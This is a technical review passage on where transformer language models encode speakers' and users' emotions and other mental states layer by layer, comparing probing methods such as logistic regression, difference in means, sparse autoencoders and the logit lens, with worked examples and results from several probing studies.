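# Where transformer language models represent the mental states of speakers and users, layer by layer

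## What does it mean to say that a layer represents a speaker's mental state?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next. They learn mostly from text written by people, whose states of mind affect what they write. An angry customer, for example, phrases a complaint differently from a contented one. Information about a writer's emotions therefore helps prediction, as *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out, and training is likely to produce it somewhere inside the model. Researchers look for this information in the numbers the model computes between input and output. The model computes them one layer at a time, so a typical finding is that "the model represents the user's sadness at layer 12". That claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for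 one is often not evidence for the others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From these, the model keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

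Every layer changes these vectors in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens: it reads from the vectors of some tokens and writes to the vectors of others. The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The word must come earlier because attention in chat models runs only backwards. Suppose each word in the message "I'm not sad any more" is one token. At "sad", attention can bring in information from "I'm" and "not", but not from "any more", however many layers the model has.

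After layer 12, a token's vector is its embedding plus everything the first twelve layers wrote to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that what one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer actively deletes it, so a result from layer 5 may still be there at layer 30. Deletion probably does happen, since many components must share the vector's limited space, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that read something and write out its negative. Finding out how often this happens to information about a speaker's mood requires measurement.

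Layer numbers mean little across models of different sizes, so researchers also use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) compared models at depths of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. These are layers 0, 9, 18, 27 and 36 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 in Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention. Layer 12 is a third of the way through the first model and 43% of the way through the second. Two models may still do different things at the same relative depth. However, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found grammatical information at roughly the same relative depth in 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, which gives the convention some support.

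Specifying a vector requires both a layer and a token position. Developers train chat models on conversations formatted as a single document, with markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. In the format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the word "Assistant" and a colon come directly before the reply. This "Assistant colon" and the last word of the user's message have separate vectors at every layer, and the two can carry different information. Studies vary a good deal in which positions they use. Zhang and Zhong read the last token of the input. Sofroniew and colleagues found their emotion directions by averaging over all the tokens of a story from the fiftieth onwards, then used those directions at single tokens.

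Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "sad" or "not sad", from the activations at a chosen layer and position. The model itself stays fixed, so the probe's accuracy on new texts shows how well those activations predict the label.

### Emotions, beliefs, knowledge and intentions

"Mental state" covers several things that a probe would have to separate. An emotion is how someone feels, and researchers describe it either by category, such as joy or fear, or by valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). A belief is what someone takes to be true, and it can be false. Since 1983, psychologists have tested whether children understand this with the false-belief task, which Keller and Eisenmann describe. A character puts an object in one place, the object is moved while the character is away, and the child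 has to say where the character will look. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where the object is from where the character thinks it is. Knowledge also requires truth and some access to the facts, so a bystander who watched the move knows where the object is. An intention is what someone means to do. Deception involves both intention and belief, since a deceiver intends another person to believe something false.

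Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether its speaker believes it, though the two are easy to confuse. Keller and Eisenmann report on a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, but this does not yet show what any speaker believes. The character in the false-belief task who says "it's where I left it" believes this false statement, and a perfect truth probe would only classify it as false.

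Probes also learn to predict their labels, and the labels do not record what anyone felt. Zhang and Zhong had a language model, Qwen3-32B, sort Reddit comments into six emotions and "neutral". Because so many were labelled neutral, the same model rewrote some of those comments to express a chosen emotion and composed further posts from scratch. Of the 29,990 items labelled "fear", only 6,794 are comments in a Reddit user's own words. Zhang and Zhong rightly call these "reference labels". One message they print includes the words "you're amazing!!" addressed to its recipient, and is labelled "sadness". The writer may have been sad, but it seems much more likely that the label is wrong, and a probe learns from it in either case.

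Sofroniew and colleagues set their labels in advance by asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. They labeled each story with the emotion they had requested, and checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand. These labels are probably cleaner, but the characters are fictional and have no real feelings. In this research, a speaker's "mental state" is therefore a state that the text attributes to the speaker. It is not the model's own state, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply any subjective experience in the model.

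### Three meanings of "at layer 12"

Suppose a user writes "I'm not sad any more", and a researcher reports that the model represents the user's state at layer 12.

**A probe can decode it there.** The researcher has collected layer-12 activations at the last word of many labelled messages, trained a probe on them, and found that it classifies this message as "not sad". Even this modest claim needs care, because the message contains the word "sad", denies the feeling, and implies that the user had it before. A probe that outputs "sad" may have detected only the word, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers respond to an emotion word whether or not the sentence negates it. A probe that outputs "not sad" may have detected only the "not". Testing the probe on messages that contain both "not" and "sad", some labelled "sad" ("I'm not happy, I'm sad") and others "not sad", would help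 show whether it detects more than these words. If the probe fails, the layer may still contain the pattern, as Tenney and colleagues warn.

**The model first computes it there.** This is a stronger claim. An attention step has to bring "not" and "sad" together at one token, and some component has to combine them into a meaning that neither word carries alone. If this happens at layer 8, the result stays in the residual stream, and probes at layers 9, 12 and 20 may all succeed. The layer 20 probe may well be the most accurate if later layers strengthen the signal, so the layer with the best probe does not reliably show where the computation took place.

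The first layer at which a probe succeeds is a better guide to where the information originates, but it can be too late or too early. The information may have existed earlier in a form that this probe could not separate, or at another token from which attention later copied it. The layer can also be too early if the vector holds "not" and "sad" separately and a flexible probe combines them. The researcher would then credit the model with a computation that the probe performed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this as a tension between a probe that measures what the activations encode and a probe that learns the task. Finding the origin requires examining the model's components. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a paper on emotion circuits, starts from the observation that earlier research had shown that models encode emotion-related signals, but not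 which components produce them.

Saying that a layer represents a speaker's mental state can mean that the model uses information about that state at that layer. Suppose the model replies "I'm glad you're feeling better". To test whether the reply depends on layer 12, one can replace that layer's activations with those from a run on "I'm sad again" (activation patching), or add a "sad" direction to them (steering), and see whether the reply turns into condolences. Probe accuracy cannot settle this, because probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

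In an extreme case, a probe might decode the user's mood almost perfectly from a vector that cannot affect any word of the reply. The vector that the last layer produces at the user's word "more" is an example. No later layer takes it as input, and the tokens of the reply can attend only to the vectors that entered each layer at earlier tokens. The final vector is used to predict the token after "more", which the input has already fixed. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the same point about brains, arguing that a state confined to one area is not usable by a second area it cannot influence.

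Some philosophers would not say that a layer represents a mental state when the only evidence is a successful probe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding (2023) that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task at hand, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The paper objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general and so somewhat less explanatory. That objection is fair, but the tie to a task is useful for mental states. A model asked to comfort the user may well use a signal of the user's sadness at layer 12, but it may carry the same signal without using it when asked to translate "I'm not sad any more" into French. A layer sweep, which trains a separate probe at each layer, tests only whether the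 activations carry the information, which is the first of Harding's requirements.

### Early history, 2017 to the chat models

The work on emotion began with a one-layer network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text strictly in sequence, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units followed the sentiment of the text. A simple threshold on this "sentiment neuron" sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at a positive or a negative value during generation, the network wrote mostly praise or mostly complaints. This was evidence that the network used the unit to generate text, as well as that sentiment could be decoded from it. With only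 one layer, the study could not compare layers. Zhang and Zhong cite later work that found emotional content spread over many neurons rather than held in one.

Depth became the main subject in 2019, with BERT, a transformer from Google. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes on every layer of six models, including BERT, for seventeen tasks. The middle layers transferred best across the tasks in transformers, while the first layer did in recurrent networks. Tenney and colleagues found a rough order in BERT, with parts of speech earliest, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, then which expressions refer to the same thing. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a city, and classified it as a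 sports team only after identifying it as the thing that got smoked.

Tenney and colleagues also used two methods to locate information in the network, and the results differed. When a probe could use all 24 layers of the larger BERT at once, it relied most on layers 9 to 20. When they gave probes one more layer at a time, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7. Their explanation is that many easy cases can be guessed from shallow statistics in the early layers, while hard cases need more layers. Information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network, and a year later *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reported that even part-of-speech information was spread across more layers than its peak layer suggested.

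These results are a doubtful guide to chat models. None of the tasks involved identifying how the speaker of a sentence felt, and BERT's attention runs in both directions, so its vector for "sad" can already include information from a later "any more". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, dates the heyday of this kind of probing to 2016–2019. Researchers have since applied the method to large left-to-right models trained for conversation, such as Qwen3, LLaMA 3 and Claude. In a product review, only the author's mood is in question, but in a conversation the model processes the user's words and then has to continue as a different speaker.

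## How do probing techniques read a mental state from a layer, and where do they disagree?

A layer produces one vector per token, and researchers have several ways to infer a mental state, such as the writer's sadness, from that vector. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) tested some of them on 4,000 short descriptions of situations, such as "I just got laid off from my job", that crowdworkers had written for ten emotions. They averaged the activations of Llama-3.2-3B over the tokens of each description. At layer 11, logistic regression identified the right emotion for 63.6% of held-out descriptions, a sparser version of it for 60.9%, and choosing the emotion with the nearest average activation for 52.1%. A classifier that used only the words, without a language model, reached 54.6%. Using the nearest-average method alone could therefore suggest that layer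 11 reveals less about emotion than the words do.

### Logistic regression and difference in means

Call the activation h. Logistic regression gives every entry of h a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total into a probability:

p(sad) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

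−Σ log p(correct label) + λ Σ wᵢ²

The first sum runs over the training texts. The second is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. A probe for several emotions has one list of weights for each. Zhang and McCoy (2026) write this probe as logits = Wh + b in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, where the logits are raw scores that a further step turns into probabilities. They also state the assumption that usually justifies such probes, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If so, a weighted sum can often pick out one concept and ignore the rest.

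Logistic regression can detect any state that a flat boundary separates from its alternatives. It will also use anything else that correlates with the label. If the sad texts in the training set are longer, a probe that measures length will do well, and its accuracy won't distinguish it from a probe that detects sadness.

Probe results also depend on the training texts. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a separate logistic regression for every pair of emotions at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B and of Mistral-7B. They used only Reddit comments that the model itself had classified correctly when asked, about 19% of the comments for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. This suited their aim of mapping how the emotions lie relative to one another. But their accuracy curves are not comparable with those of Bollepally and colleagues,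 because they cover only texts the model could already classify, and because telling two emotions apart is easier than choosing among ten.

Difference in means needs no training beyond averaging. Its direction is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other, and its score for a new text is the weighted sum along that direction:

d = μ(sad) − μ(not sad), score = d · h

A threshold halfway between the two averages turns the score into a classification. With many emotions, researchers subtract the average over all of them, or assign a text to the nearest class average, as in the 52.1% result above. Each entry of h is weighted by the gap between its two class averages, so an entry with the same average in both classes gets no weight, even if it would help tell the classes apart.

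### A worked example with two features

Suppose half the texts are sad, and each text's activation has only two features. The features average (1, 0) for sad texts and (0, 0) for the others. Within each class, both are normally distributed with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. We could think of the first feature as rising with both sadness and formality, and the second as mostly following formality.

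Difference in means uses the direction (1, 0), so it classifies a text as sad if the first feature exceeds 0.5 and ignores the other feature. Each class average lies half a standard deviation from this threshold. Because the feature is normally distributed within each class, the method classifies Φ(0.5), or about 69%, of texts correctly.

The best linear probe also takes account of how the features vary together. Its direction is

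w = Σ⁻¹(μ(sad) − μ(not sad)), which is proportional to (1, −0.8)

where Σ now stands for the covariance matrix within each class. Along this direction the two averages still differ by 1, but the variance within each class falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, because the second feature cancels much of the noise in the first. The standard deviation is 0.6, each average lies 0.83 standard deviations from the threshold, and the accuracy is about 80%. For example, take a text with features (1.2, 1.5). Difference in means calls it sad, since 1.2 is above 0.5. The better probe computes 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0 and calls it not sad: the text is formal, and its formality accounts for the high first feature.

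So a large weight in a logistic regression is no evidence that the feature represents the state. Here, the second feature alone would classify sad texts no better than chance.

Two probing methods can produce different layer curves from the same model. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0) at both layer 8 and layer 16, but the covariance between the two dimensions is 0 at layer 8 and 0.8 at layer 16. Difference in means has 69% accuracy at both layers, while logistic regression, with enough data, rises from 69% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. Both curves are correct. They both depend on the distance between the class means, but the logistic regression curve also depends on how much of the remaining variation the probe can cancel.

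Each Llama-3.2-3B activation has 3,072 entries, so it is difficult to estimate how they vary together from a few hundred texts, and a probe can easily fit noise. The logistic regression's penalty, whose strength is λ, helps reduce this overfitting. As λ grows, the regression's direction approaches the difference in means (exactly, if the classes are balanced). A study that tunes λ separately at each layer, as Bollepally and colleagues did, may therefore be using something close to difference in means at one layer and something quite different at another.

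### The emotion-vector recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues extended difference in means to 171 emotions at once. Their procedure at any one layer is as follows.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 altogether. Every emotion has the same topics, so the topics contribute about equally to every emotion's average.
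2. The model reads each story, and the researchers average its activations from the 50th token to the last. By then the emotion should be apparent. For a story of T tokens the average is a = (h₅₀ + … + h_T) / (T − 49).
3. They average these vectors over an emotion's 1,200 stories to get μₑ, then subtract the mean across all the emotions: vₑ = μₑ − (μ₁ + … + μ₁₇₁) / 171. What all the stories share, such as being short fiction by Claude, drops out.
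4. They run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and find the principal components of those activations, the directions along which they vary most. They keep the top K components, p₁ to p_K, that together explain 50% of the variance, and remove them from every emotion vector: uₑ = vₑ − Σ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ.
5. To read an emotion from a new text, they measure how far the activation at a token points along uₑ.

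Step 4 does roughly what logistic regression did in the two-feature example. If neutral texts vary in the same way as those in that example, 90% of their variance lies along (1, 1), so the recipe removes that one component. Removing it changes the difference in means from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and raises its accuracy from 69% to about 79%, almost the best any linear probe can do. In a real model, the gain depends on whether neutral text varies in the same ways as emotional text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the step removed some token-to-token noise but did not change their qualitative findings.

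The original method leaves some steps unspecified. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated it on Gemma 2 27B, a model without chat training. The original neutral transcripts were unpublished, so Hollowell generated 500 dialogues to replace them. The original also does not specify whether to apply the cleaning separately at each layer, which Hollowell chose to do. The cleaning removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. Hollowell also read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, which supports the labels, though Hollowell was the only rater.

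Cleaning emotion vectors by removing the main components of neutral dialogues can weaken a signal as well as strengthen one. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, applied the method to the embedding table, before any layer had run. In the four smaller models, cleaning raised the correlation between the main direction among the emotion vectors and human ratings of valence from almost zero (0.03 to 0.07) to about 0.5. The correlation between the second direction and arousal fell in all six models. A possible explanation is that the neutral dialogues still differed in how lively they were, so removing their main components also removed some arousal. Hollowell did not test this, but the measured curve for arousal across layers clearly depends on which text is treated as neutral.

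*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that removes the neutral components but skips the subtraction in step 3. This probably doesn't harm the paper's main analysis, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean itself. It would matter if someone used the vectors to compare emotions directly.

The baseline also matters. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the average for neutral texts rather than the average across emotions, and found that none of the small models tested gave "happy" and "sad" vectors pointing in opposite directions. The lowest cosine similarity between the two was 0.32, where −1 means opposite and 1 means identical directions. The change of baseline may explain this result, though Jeong took it as a failure of the method from Sofroniew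 and colleagues. With a neutral baseline, both vectors contain whatever separates emotional text in general from neutral text. If that shared part is 1.4 times as long as each of two exactly opposite parts for happiness and sadness, and at right angles to them, the similarity is 0.32. Subtracting the average across emotions would remove most of the shared part.

### Sparse, dense and two-layer probes

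In logistic regression, an L2 penalty, λ Σ wᵢ², shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, so the probe is dense. An L1 penalty, λ Σ |wᵢ|, sets many weights to exactly zero and produces a sparse probe. Comparing the two probes is a way to test whether the information is in a few entries or in many.

In Bollepally and colleagues' comparison, the sparse probe at layer 11 dropped 63.4% of its weights and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. It still used between 858 and 1,318 of the 3,072 entries for each emotion, and no single entry ranked among the top 20 for all ten emotions. This is decent evidence against a single "emotion neuron" in that layer. The 2.7-point loss means little because the test set had only 800 descriptions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points.

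A zero weight does not show that an entry is uninformative. If two entries carry nearly the same signal, the L1 penalty may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different set of texts could reverse which one is kept. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the activations would leave the dense probe's accuracy unchanged but could turn a sparse solution into one that needs every entry.

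Neither probe can detect a state that depends on a combination of features unless the layer has already combined them. Let s be 1 if a message contains "sad" and 0 if it contains "happy", and let n be 1 if it contains "not". Treating "not happy" as sad, the writer is sad when exactly one of s and n is 1. No weighted sum with a threshold gets all four cases right; the best gets three. A two-layer neural probe can do it, because it has an intermediate step:

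p(sad) = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two intermediate units are enough here, since ReLU(s − n) + ReLU(n − s) equals 1 when the writer is sad and 0 otherwise.

A curve from two-layer probes can therefore rise earlier than a linear one, because it shows where the relevant information is available, even if the model has not yet combined it. The linear curve is a better guide to when the model has combined that information, though it may miss a result stored in nonlinear form. Choi and Weber found that the arrangement of emotions in their models was modestly curved but close to linear, which suggests that linear probes lose little when sorting emotions into categories. Their data do not settle the separate problem of negation.

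### Principal components, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

The remaining techniques find or read directions without training on emotion labels. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The largest variation need not be related to emotion. In the two-feature example, the first component runs along roughly (0.76, 0.65) and accounts for 86% of the variance, but classifies only 61% of texts correctly. The second accounts for 14% and classifies 76% correctly. Differences in vector length can also dominate the variation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for this in Gemma 3 4B by comparing the first component with vector length and repeating the analysis on vectors scaled to equal length.

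Researchers studying emotion usually apply principal component analysis to the emotion vectors rather than to raw activations, which removes much of the irrelevant variation beforehand. They then check whether the first component correlates with human valence ratings. In Hollowell's replication, the correlation was 0.72, but the first component accounted for only 26.7% of the variance among the vectors.

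This correlation can drop between layers without any loss of information. In Google's Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that it peaked at up to 0.83 and then collapsed around layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little, however. Any two layers had a similarity score of at least 0.73, where 1 means the same arrangement. The researchers conclude that the model preserves valence information through the collapse. This is the likelier explanation, since valence may just have stopped being the largest difference among the vectors. A supervised probe trained on valence at layer 18 would test it directly.

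A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, few of them active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), h′ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training makes the autoencoder's output h′ match the layer's activation h while keeping most entries of the feature vector f at zero, for instance by minimising ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|. The autoencoder used in *Falsehood and Impossibility* turns 2,560 numbers at layer 12 into 16,384 features and replaces ReLU with a slightly different activation function. Researchers then have to find out what the features respond to, and name and filter them by hand. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) points out that this manual work makes a direct comparison with supervised probes difficult.

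One way to avoid relying on feature names is to select features using the labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this on emotion data, training a logistic regression on only the 1, 20 or 100 features whose firing is most informative about the emotion label. It repeats the selection within each part of the training data, so that the texts used to check the choice of features don't influence it. Using one feature tests whether the autoencoder has isolated the emotion, while using 100 tests whether some combination of features preserves it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, notes that a probe on the full activation should beat any single feature, because it can combine every dimension and is trained on the labels.

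Sparse autoencoders can isolate a state that nobody labeled, but they can also miss a state by splitting it among several features or failing to reconstruct it. Most are trained on one layer, so feature 300 at layer 12 need not correspond to feature 300 at layer 13. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are not autoencoder features, although Jeong describes them that way.

The logit lens uses the model's own output step. A model ends by multiplying its last activation by an unembedding matrix U, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, or to a direction v:

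scores = U · norm(h), or scores = U · v

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. When Sofroniew and colleagues projected the "sad" vector in this way, the top tokens included "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The method requires no training and is easy to interpret, but it works only if the layer already represents the concept in a form that the output step can decode.

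Hollowell's six-model study found that the logit lens can miss emotion information already present in a model's embeddings. For each emotion vector in Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell used the lens to rank the emotion's own word among the model's 256,000 tokens. After the first layer the median rank was about 128,000, no better than chance. It entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23 of 46, yet cleaned vectors from the embedding table already correlated with human valence ratings. In the 2B and 9B models, the same test succeeded from the first layer onwards. The onset depends on the rank threshold. In the 27B models, the median word reached the top 1,000 at layer 29 and the top 100 at layer 34. A logit-lens curve shows when a direction starts to favour emotion words in the output, which may be long after a probe can detect the emotion.

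### Checks on a probe

A text-only baseline tests how much a classifier can do without the model. A common one is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, TF-IDF scored 54.6%, almost the same as the 54.5% of a dense probe on averaged token embeddings. This makes sense because averaged embeddings are also a kind of word count, with no information about context.

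Subtracting this text-only baseline turns a high, gently rising curve into a hump that starts from zero. The embeddings already have 83% of layer 11's advantage over chance (10%), but they have no advantage over the text-only baseline, which layer 11 exceeds by 9 points.

Removing emotion words from the texts does not always remove the vocabulary that identifies an emotion. Hollowell tested whether emotion vectors from stories on half of the topics could be matched with vectors from stories on the other half. Simple word counts matched about 88% of the 171 emotions correctly, as well as the model's activations did, and removing the emotion names made no difference. Stories about grief presumably share other vocabulary even when none contains the word "grief".

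Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion through the situation alone, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation. Probes separated these vignettes from neutral ones almost perfectly. Vividness does not explain this success, because the probe gave 24 equally vivid neutral stories an average probability of only 0.04 of being emotional. Keeman also tested whether probes transfer between the vignettes and texts with emotion words. In the smallest chat model, probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 on the vignettes, while probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 on texts with emotion words, so probes do learn to rely on emotion words when the training texts contain them.

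Keeman's text-only baseline is a fixed list of emotion and sentiment words. A classifier trained on the vignettes' own vocabulary would be a harder test. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Keeman compares them with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the chance accuracy for eight classes, but the chance level for AUROC is 0.5.

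Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe is learning the task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The only way to succeed on new sentences is to memorise which word has which label. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

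If a probe scores high on both the real task and the control task, it can memorise words, so its success on the real task proves little. Accounting for the control changed the ranking of layers in ELMo, a recurrent language model. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second had a substantially larger gap between real and control accuracy. Word identity is usually easiest to read in early layers, so subtracting control accuracy tends to lower the early part of a layer-by-layer accuracy curve and move its peak later.

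Shuffling labels is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control. Bollepally and colleagues shuffled the emotion labels of their training texts, and the probe scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. This rules out some errors in the test procedure. But random labels on individual training texts don't help predict the labels of new texts, so even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score about 10%. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each of the 100 story topics a random label and test the probe on new stories about the same topics.

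Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does in the end. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first few labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides train a probe on these, use it to predict the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so 0.5 costs one bit and 0.9 costs about 0.15. The total is

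description length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label, given a probe trained on the earlier batches)

where n₁ is the size of the first batch. A short description means that a probe finds the pattern quickly and predicts it confidently. At layer 11, Bollepally and colleagues reached 58.7% with 80 training texts per emotion and 63.6% with 320. A layer that started at 40% and also ended at 63.6% would have the same height on an accuracy curve but a longer description. The method is particularly useful when accuracy reaches its ceiling. Keeman's probes for emotional against neutral text hit an AUROC of 1.000 in the first third of the network or soon after, so their curve is flat from there on. Description length could still distinguish those layers.

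### Comparisons on the same emotion data

Bollepally and colleagues trained probes with both penalties at all 29 levels of Llama-3.2-3B, from the embeddings to the last layer. They also computed Fisher's ratio, a geometric measure that divides the spread between the emotions' averages by the spread within each emotion. The ratio peaked at layer 13, while the dense probe did best at layer 11.

The two-feature example suggests how the two measures can peak at different layers without either being wrong. Fisher's ratio, in the form they used, adds up the variance of each feature and ignores covariance. Raising the covariance from 0 to 0.8 therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, although the best probe's accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. In their results, accuracy was similar from about layer 8 to layer 17, so the difference between layers 11 and 13 is too small to support a claim about where emotion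 is represented.

Some measures of the "best layer" are a poor basis for locating an emotion. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, computed vectors for 21 emotion categories in twelve models, subtracted their overall mean and chose the layer where the average cosine similarity between them was lowest. But subtracting the mean makes the vectors add up to zero. If all 21 have the same length, their average similarity is therefore exactly −1/20 at every layer, no matter how well the emotions separate. Differences between layers on this measure come from differences in the vectors' lengths.

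The same study gives a good reason to compare techniques within one pipeline. When Jeong used an identical procedure on different models, the similarities between emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across five model families. When Jeong kept the model fixed and varied eight choices in the procedure, including token position, layer and baseline, the correlation fell to 0.02 or 0.03 in both models tested. Jeong reports only one figure per model, so it is unclear which choices lowered the correlation most. Still, two published layer curves may well disagree because of their procedures rather than their models. Their layer numbers may not match either, since Jeong notes that output N in one popular software library is N + 1 in another, which counts the embeddings as the first entry.

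The table sets out how to read a layer curve from each technique.

| Technique | What it assumes | What its layer curve measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dense (L2) | A weighted sum of all entries separates the classes | How well the labels can be predicted from such a sum | Uses words, topic or length that go along with the label |
| Logistic regression, sparse (L1) | A subset of entries is enough | How well a limited set of entries predicts the labels | Drops near-duplicates, which then look uninformative |
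| Difference in means | The state shifts the average, and other variation is unrelated | How far apart the averages are, relative to the spread along that line | Misses what correlated features could add |
| Emotion vector with neutral components removed | Neutral text varies in irrelevant ways only | How strongly activations point along the cleaned direction | Removes real signal, or keeps the vocabulary of the stories |
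| Two-layer neural probe | The label may depend on combinations of features | Whether the ingredients of the state are available | Credits the model with a step that the probe performs |
| Principal components | The state is a main source of variation | Whether the leading component follows the state | Suggests a loss when the components only change order |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The state matches one or a few learned features | How well the selected features predict the state | Misses a state split among features or not reconstructed |
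| Logit lens | The layer already writes in a form the output step can read | When words for the state rise in the output vocabulary | Dates the information too late |

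## At which layers are emotions easiest to decode?

Three research groups have trained emotion probes on the same small chat model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, and each found that the probes worked best at different layers. Bollepally and colleagues reached their highest accuracy at layer 11 of 28, and Zhang and Zhong at layer 14. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) found that the best layer was 8 for one combination of texts and prompt, and 23 for another. Since the model is the same, the differences must come from the texts, prompts, token positions and probes.

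### The layer sweeps

Zhang and Zhong used a two-layer neural probe on the last token to sort about 400,000 Reddit-style texts into seven classes. They tested only five depths. At 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the way through the model, accuracy was 0.74, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77 for LLaMA 3.2-3B, and 0.64, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.79 for Qwen3-4B. LLaMA's accuracy was highest at layer 14, but untested layers such as 10 or 18 might have done better.

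Bollepally and colleagues' probes used activations averaged over the whole text and reached 63.6% accuracy at layer 11. Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17 (29 to 61% of the way through the model), then declined toward the final layers.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also used logistic regression at every layer, but on the last token, in five chat models from the Llama and Gemma families. Their texts include tweets labeled with one of six emotions based on their hashtags, and crowdworkers' short accounts of events that had made them feel a certain way. They gave the models each set of texts with no instruction, with a short question about the emotion, and with a question plus two solved examples.

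In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the vignettes without an instruction peaked at 0.71 at layers 8 and 9, fell to 0.65 by layer 17, and recovered to 0.69 by the last layer. With the short question, it peaked at 0.79 at layers 17 and 18 and stayed at or above 0.76 after that. The question made a larger difference for the tweets. Without an instruction, their accuracy peaked at 0.56 at layers 8 and 9, but with the question it reached 0.82 at layer 23 and stayed within 0.01 of that in later layers.

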